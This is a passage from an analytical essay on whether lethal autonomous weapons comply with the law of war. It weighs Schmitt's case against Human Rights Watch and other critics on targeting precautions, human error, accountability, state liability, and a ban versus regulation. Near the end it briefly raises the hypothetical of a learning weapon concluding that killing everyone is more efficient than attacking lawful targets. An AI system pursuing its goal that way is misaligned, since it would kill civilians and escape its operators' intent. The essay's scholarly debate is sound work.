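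How many precautions attackers must take depends on what is "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Attackers need not send a surveillance drone if they have more important work for it elsewhere. They may also reject a human-controlled weapon if it is less likely to succeed than an autonomous one or would put its operator at significant risk. Schmitt acknowledges "a fair degree of elasticity" in this standard but still thinks the rule should reassure those who want a ban.

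That seems too hopeful, because these exceptions cover some of the main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. Where jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, as in Ukraine, remotely piloted weapons may not work, and crewed aircraft put their crews in danger. The rule therefore restricts an army less in hard fighting against a capable enemy than when it has safe alternatives that work.

The same rule can require an attacker to use an autonomous weapon. Wood imagines an enemy command post in a city with five to ten civilian staff inside, and assumes the post is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, since it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood concludes that if these are the options, the attacker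 must send the drone.

One could object that the drone picks out those civilians and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that in both cases the attacker is aiming at the command post, and that the drone only carries out a process. This reply is good if the bomb is the only alternative, but it fits less well with Schmitt's rule on doubt, because an attacker who knows that the drone shoots cleaners has let it fire at people whose status is uncertain. On Schmitt's account, the attacker should probably choose a stricter setting, even if some soldiers then escape.

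### Human error and human feeling

Schmitt gives two examples of people misjudging targets. In 1994, American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. Mistakes aboard a radar plane contributed. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them. The official investigation suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" might have led them to fit the data to what they expected.

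These disasters show that having a human in the loop is not enough to prevent terrible mistakes, but they do not show that machines would make fewer. Schmitt chose both cases because people got them wrong, so they don't indicate how often people get such decisions right. The computers on the Vincennes correctly tracked the aircraft's change of height, but that is very different from recognising an airliner. An autonomous weapon with the same data might also have fired.

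Comparing people and machines would require error rates for both in similar fighting. Bo points out that good statistics on human targeting errors don't exist. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his May 2025 reply to Bo, Schwarz and Renic, Heller calls this a legitimate concern. But he says that psychologists have learned a good deal about how people decide under pressure, and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't include the rate at which soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* doubts that the comparison is possible, because a weapon's reliability depends on who is using it and where.

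Heller also argues, probably correctly, that machines can train on far more situations than soldiers, who cannot practise under a real fear of death. But soldiers bring a lifetime's knowledge of other people to situations they never trained for, as the example of the mother and the toy guns shows.

Schmitt replies to Human Rights Watch's point about compassion that emotions also lead people to commit atrocities, citing Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. That is fair, but it does not address the worry about dictators, who sometimes fall because their troops refuse to shoot. Mass killing also does not always come from rage. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, place autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing and argue that they dehumanise the people they target. The genocide in Rwanda was organised as well as frenzied, so removing the anger would remove only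 part of the danger.

Heller goes further than Schmitt and doubts that compassion makes war more humane overall. He argues that sparing someone whom a soldier may lawfully kill can have bad consequences later, and that compassion comes with prejudice and other harmful feelings. Whether or not he is right, the rules on attacks do not require compassion, so its absence is a moral objection to the weapons and only indirectly evidence that an army would break the law with them.

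### Judgement made in advance

Bo thinks that distinction and proportionality require people to evaluate a situation in context, so she would object even if machines came to recognise tanks and uniforms better than soldiers do. On this view nobody can list beforehand all the facts that might make harm "excessive" or a precaution "feasible". Schieman sees related difficulties for machines, because the rules are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and following them can require reasoning about a situation as a whole. Schwarz and Renic add that the law developed around human beings, with all their flaws. According to *Target profiles* (2020), by the advocacy group Article 36, governments in Geneva broadly agree that people must apply the law and machines cannot.

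Schmitt could accept that last point, since on his account people apply the law when they set the limits and decide to launch. He and the critics disagree about how far ahead of a strike a person can judge it. A limit that a commander sets for the next ten minutes, over a known stretch of road, is not very different from an ordinary order to fire. If the limit lasts a week and covers a whole province, situations will arise that nobody considered. Schmitt's method becomes less convincing as the time and area grow, and he does not say where it stops working.

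In his reply, Heller complains that the critics never explain why following the law always takes human judgement. He thinks the law has a "machine logic", with simple pairs such as combatant and civilian, or fighting and surrendering, because soldiers under fire could not apply anything more complicated. His argument is persuasive for much of the rule of distinction, where his examples come from, but it is harder to extend to proportionality because there is no visible sign that harm is excessive.

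Schmitt also proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may pass this test in the air and at sea in the near future, but that in dense cities it could take decades or never happen. The test is stricter than it first appears, because the state, rather than the critics, has to deal with the lack of statistics on human error.

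Bo thinks that setting humans against machines is misleading, because they increasingly work together. Most of the recent evidence supports her, since it concerns software that recommends targets to people and is not an autonomous weapon. She cites a press report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. Schwarz and Renic quote an account of the American Project Maven in which an operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than a thousand targets in 24 hours, according to Responsible Statecraft. That figure alone does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets, because planners may have prepared many of the strikes beforehand.

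A person who approves a target in 20 seconds hardly exercises the judgement that critics want to preserve, and removing that person might make little difference. But such quick approvals should trouble Schmitt too, because his safeguards depend on people taking the time to verify targets and set sensible limits. Accuracy does not make up for a lack of care. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* points out that a strike can count as "precise" simply because it hits its intended target, even if the target was unlawful or the harm to civilians was excessive.

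In work presented in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha argues that AI could help the US Army both return fire against enemy artillery more quickly and check its targets better, with no change to the law. Artillery is a favourable case because a gun that has just fired is identifiable as a military target, but the army would still have to find out whether civilians were living next to it.

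## Who is responsible, and whether to ban the weapons in advance

Human Rights Watch asks whom to hold responsible for an unlawful attack, and Schmitt's argument needs an answer because his safeguards depend on people. He calls the question "very reasonable". Human Rights Watch's own answer is that the law cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. Schmitt says this rests on a false premise, because a person may be responsible for what a weapon does without controlling the particular attack.

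### The people Schmitt holds responsible

Anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for those crimes, and so is a superior who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing. Schmitt thinks such cases are unlikely and expects more trouble from misuse. An operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a machine that cannot recognise civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mix. A commander is also guilty if they ordered the attack, knew it was coming and failed to stop it, or learned of it later and took no action against those involved.

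Schmitt and Thurnher exclude designers from responsibility, unless the designers built the system specifically to commit a war crime. They conclude that humans "will always be accountable" for the use of these weapons, because the existing rules on war crimes cover "recklessness or criminal misuse".

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch accepts part of this argument, agreeing that a person who deploys a robot with the intent to kill civilians is criminally responsible. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof lists much the same situations as Schmitt and calls them "the easy cases".

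### A strike that nobody intended

In one of Crootof's harder examples, a naval weapon patrolling a set region for enemy warships torpedoes a cruise ship, though nobody intended this or acted recklessly. She thinks such accidents are inevitable. Software with millions of lines of code contains errors that testing misses, and even safety-conscious industries have had disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the Challenger shuttle. In war, people also act in haste on poor information, while an enemy tries to make the machine fail.

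War crimes generally require a wilful act, which courts usually take to mean intention or recklessness. The Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter, requiring intent and knowledge for most crimes. An officer who tested the naval weapon, kept it away from known shipping routes and had no warning of the fault would probably be innocent under either standard.

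*Mind the Gap* also examines command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch treats the robot as the subordinate and concludes that the doctrine does not fit. A robot has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime, and nobody can punish it. Its commander may also be unable to foresee the attack or to react fast enough to stop it. This objection largely does not apply to Schmitt's argument, in which the commander answers for the people who program and operate the machine. But his version would not make the commander liable in the cruise ship case either, because if the operator committed no crime, the commander did not fail to prevent one.

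Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It probably should, because unlike soldiers, copies of the same program share the same faults. After a first accident, a commander who launched the naval weapon again without finding out what went wrong could hardly plead ignorance. This depends on someone investigating, which Schmitt and Thurnher say the law already requires where a war crime is possible. This reasoning is weaker for weapons that keep learning after launch, because the copies gradually stop being alike.

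In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo examined attacks in which people use semi-autonomous weapons or rely on AI to help choose targets. She argued that the war crime of attacking civilians should cover people who knowingly accept the risk of killing them. But she found that in most attacks of this kind, the person's state of mind would not meet even this lower standard, because working with the machine changes what people know and notice. Schmitt and Thurnher rely on recklessness to hold careless users responsible, and Bo's finding suggests that this will often fail even when a human has approved the target.

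Human Rights Watch calls the obstacles to holding anyone responsible "insurmountable", but Bo disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability. One way to narrow those gaps would be to punish people who fail to step in. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes her example, in which a weapon programmed to attack a tank attacks a bus full of civilians instead. She asks whether a person who doesn't stop it commits a war crime. Punishing that failure could work for human-supervised systems, but not for a weapon that has lost contact with its operators.

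None of this makes the weapons unlawful per se. Crootof points out that a weapon's legality has never depended on whether a court could convict someone for what it did. Ordinary missiles also malfunction and kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime. The critics' more serious worry is that such deaths could become common.

### Making the state pay

Crootof proposes relying less on criminal law and making states answer for "war torts", her term for serious violations of international humanitarian law, whether or not any individual is guilty. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and modern tort law developed partly because industrial machines injured people whom nobody had meant to hurt. Most of the law needed for war torts already exists, since a state that commits a violation owes full reparation, which can include compensation and a formal apology.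 She thinks the state is the right party to pay because it chooses the weapons, is best placed to make them safe and has the money.

Schmitt wrote in 2015 that states can be responsible when their forces use autonomous weapons unlawfully. *Mind the Gap* concedes that it would be "relatively" easy to hold the state responsible, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reports that the UN's work on these weapons reaffirms the principle of state responsibility.

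Holding a state responsible can be difficult because the state must have broken a rule. Schmitt judges proportionality by what the attacker reasonably expected, so an accident that nobody could have foreseen may not be a violation, and the state would then owe the victims nothing. Human Rights Watch would instead ask whether the weapon itself made a reasonable decision when it fired. Crootof assumes that the machine's action was a serious violation, which Schmitt need not accept. She also argues for strict liability, which does not depend on fault, but states would probably have to agree to that first.

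Governments have been reluctant to admit fault. Iran sued the United States over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, then settled in 1996, paying $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault. Crootof suspects that governments object more to moral blame than to paying compensation, and thinks a separate category of war torts might make them more willing to accept responsibility.

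Victims whose governments will not take up their case have fewer options. According to *Mind the Gap*, American law protects the armed forces from lawsuits over wartime combat and usually protects contractors who built a weapon to the government's specifications. Human Rights Watch also objects that compensation does not punish anyone. "Always accountable" is therefore too strong a claim about individuals, and Schmitt relied on individual responsibility and war crimes trials in 2013.

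### The case against a ban

Human Rights Watch wanted to prevent these problems with a preemptive ban. Schmitt called that insupportable in "law, policy, and operational good sense", but his legal argument gives little reason to reject a ban, because states may ban weapons that are lawful today. He later cited chemical weapons as an example of useful weapons that states had given up, and Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) notes that states banned blinding lasers without agreeing that they were already illegal. A treaty can also forbid development and production, whereas the existing rules mostly concern use. Even if Schmitt is right that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, his case against the ban has to rest on policy.

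Schmitt's main policy argument against a ban is that too little was known in 2013 to justify one. It was possible, though unproven, that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians than weapons under human control, so a ban might deprive commanders of a way to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch argued that the same uncertainty favored a ban. It borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible damage. It added that armed forces rarely give up a technology once they have invested heavily in it.

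Whether to ban autonomous weapons in advance depends a lot on which mistake would be easier to correct, since uncertainty alone cannot settle the question. States can amend or leave a treaty that turns out to be unnecessary, but it is much harder to remove a cheap weapon from dozens of arsenals. This favours Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, although civilians might die while the treaty is in force because an attacker had to use a cruder weapon.

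In 2015 Schmitt added that a ban would take away a weapon that the law sometimes requires a commander to use. He also suggested that an autonomous aircraft could have stopped the Iraqi helicopters that were slaughtering Kurds and Marsh Arabs in 1991. This is a poor example because crewed fighters could have done the same. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that semi-autonomous weapons can also be precise while a human decides whether to fire. A ban would therefore lead to more civilian deaths mainly where a human-controlled weapon could not carry out the attack, for instance because of jamming.

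Human Rights Watch also doubts that armies would use autonomous weapons only where they are safe. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at an isolated target in an empty desert. Armies went on to use them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history is a good reason for a government to want a ban, though it does not refute Schmitt's desert case as a matter of law.

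Schmitt's argument about soldiers is easier to accept. The law doesn't require attackers to put themselves in danger, and until 1949 it dealt almost entirely with protecting combatants. He thinks it would defeat the law's purpose to prohibit a weapon that saves soldiers without adding to the risk for civilians. But the two sides disagree about whether autonomous weapons add to that risk, and Dorf pointed out that soldiers can already stay out of danger by using remotely piloted drones.

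Schmitt also doubted that states would ban a weapon before anyone had fielded it. The only modern precedent he found was the 1995 ban on permanently blinding lasers, and armed forces gave up little by accepting it because lasers that dazzle temporarily can generally do the same job. Human Rights Watch sees the laser treaty as a model and recalls that opponents of the landmine and cluster munition treaties had also called a ban impossible. Schmitt's distinction between lasers and autonomous weapons holds up fairly well, because a weapon that keeps working after it loses contact with its operator has no such easy substitute. The landmine and cluster munition treaties show that many states will give up useful weapons, but only after long experience of the harm, and the United States joined neither treaty. Human Rights Watch hopes that stigma would restrain countries that stayed outside a ban.

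### Why armed forces want autonomy

Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that the Pentagon would limit lethal autonomous weapons to local defence. They expected "operational realities" to push the United States into giving up human control of individual lethal attacks. Remote control takes many people, by one estimate at least 55 for a single Predator drone. An enemy can also jam the link or attack it through cyberspace. They also thought combat might become too fast for human operators, in which case a force that waited for human approval would always be reacting to its enemy.

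The prediction about jamming has proved accurate in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch regards some of these advantages as dangers. People may be unable to call back a weapon that needs no communications link, and machines that react to each other at great speed could escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening. Human Rights Watch also fears an arms race in which states would field systems they had not properly tested.

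These military reasons help explain why the major powers resist a ban, which is the only point Schmitt and Thurnher use them to make. The same reasons also make it less likely that armed forces would confine the weapons to empty deserts and open seas.

### Regulation instead of a ban

In July 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They warned that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. Schmitt replied the next month in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them*, published by Just Security. He found their reasoning "viscerally appealing" and accepted that people would use autonomous weapons to commit war crimes, but thought the right test was whether the risks outweighed the military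 and humanitarian benefits.

Schmitt made two concessions that are missing from the 2013 articles. He wrote that proportionality judgements become less reliable the longer a weapon has been out and the farther it has travelled, unless its programming allows little or no civilian harm. This partly answers the question of how far in advance a commander can judge an attack. He also worried about very advanced learning systems, though two years earlier he had dismissed machines with a life of their own as a Hollywood invention. He had asked an expert whether such a system might learn that killing everyone was more efficient than attacking only lawful targets. The expert said it could not happen in the foreseeable future but would not rule it out as AI improved, which gave Schmitt "great pause".

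Schmitt preferred regulation modeled on existing treaties. States could keep autonomous weapons out of cities, much as they already restrict incendiary weapons near concentrations of civilians, and could limit sales. He thought a weapon might remain under meaningful human control if its operators could easily recall it, if its programming narrowly limited its targets, or if its designers controlled how and how much it learned. He did not rule out a ban "at some later date". His position is fairly close to that of the Red Cross, which wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

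Human Rights Watch thinks regulation would be too weak. An army that owns the weapons may break the limits when a battle goes badly, a repressive government may remove them from the software, and outsiders would have to investigate each use to find out whether it was lawful. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce if states joined it, but Schmitt doubted that "the States that matter" would.

### What governments have done since

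Schmitt had claimed that the weapons were still on the drawing board, but his own 2015 post names the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, as a weapon that finds and attacks targets without human intervention. That same year, Human Rights Watch was still saying that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. The disagreement is partly about definitions. But if munitions that find tanks on their own count, it is too late to ban the whole category preemptively.

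Schmitt was also wrong to think it unlikely that any state would seriously consider a ban. By November 2016, 14 states had called for one. Crootof remarked that they were "hardly military or technological powerhouses", though one of them, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons. The countries with the most to lose from a ban were less keen. By Crootof's account, Britain openly opposed one and Russia doubted that further talks would be useful.

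Schmitt and Thurnher's more careful prediction, that an international consensus on a ban was "highly implausible", has held up so far. States voted on autonomous weapons at the UN in October 2026. In November a conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draft an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The talks run by consensus, so a few governments can keep a ban out of the text. States may still agree on limits of the kind Schmitt proposed in 2015. If those limits are not legally binding, the critics will have gained little beyond the existing law, which Schmitt already considers sufficient.

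### The Lieber Manual

Schmitt and Sean Watts now lead the Lieber Institute's project to write a guide to that existing law, the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, with Klaudia Klonowska as managing director. The manual is for commanders and legal advisers, and covers the development, fielding and use of AI in military operations, a much wider subject than autonomous weapons. Drafting began in January 2025, and the institute expects the project to run into 2027.

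The drafters are consulting outside experts and representatives of states. They have held workshops on naval operations, cyber operations and armies that fight alongside allies, and the Strauss Center arranged one with AI companies. In April 2026 legal experts met at Columbia Law School to discuss state responsibility for operations that use AI, the part of the accountability problem that Schmitt's 2013 articles left out. Like the manuals he cited in 2013, the new manual will not bind any government, but it could appear before the Geneva experts finish their draft, due by late 2028.
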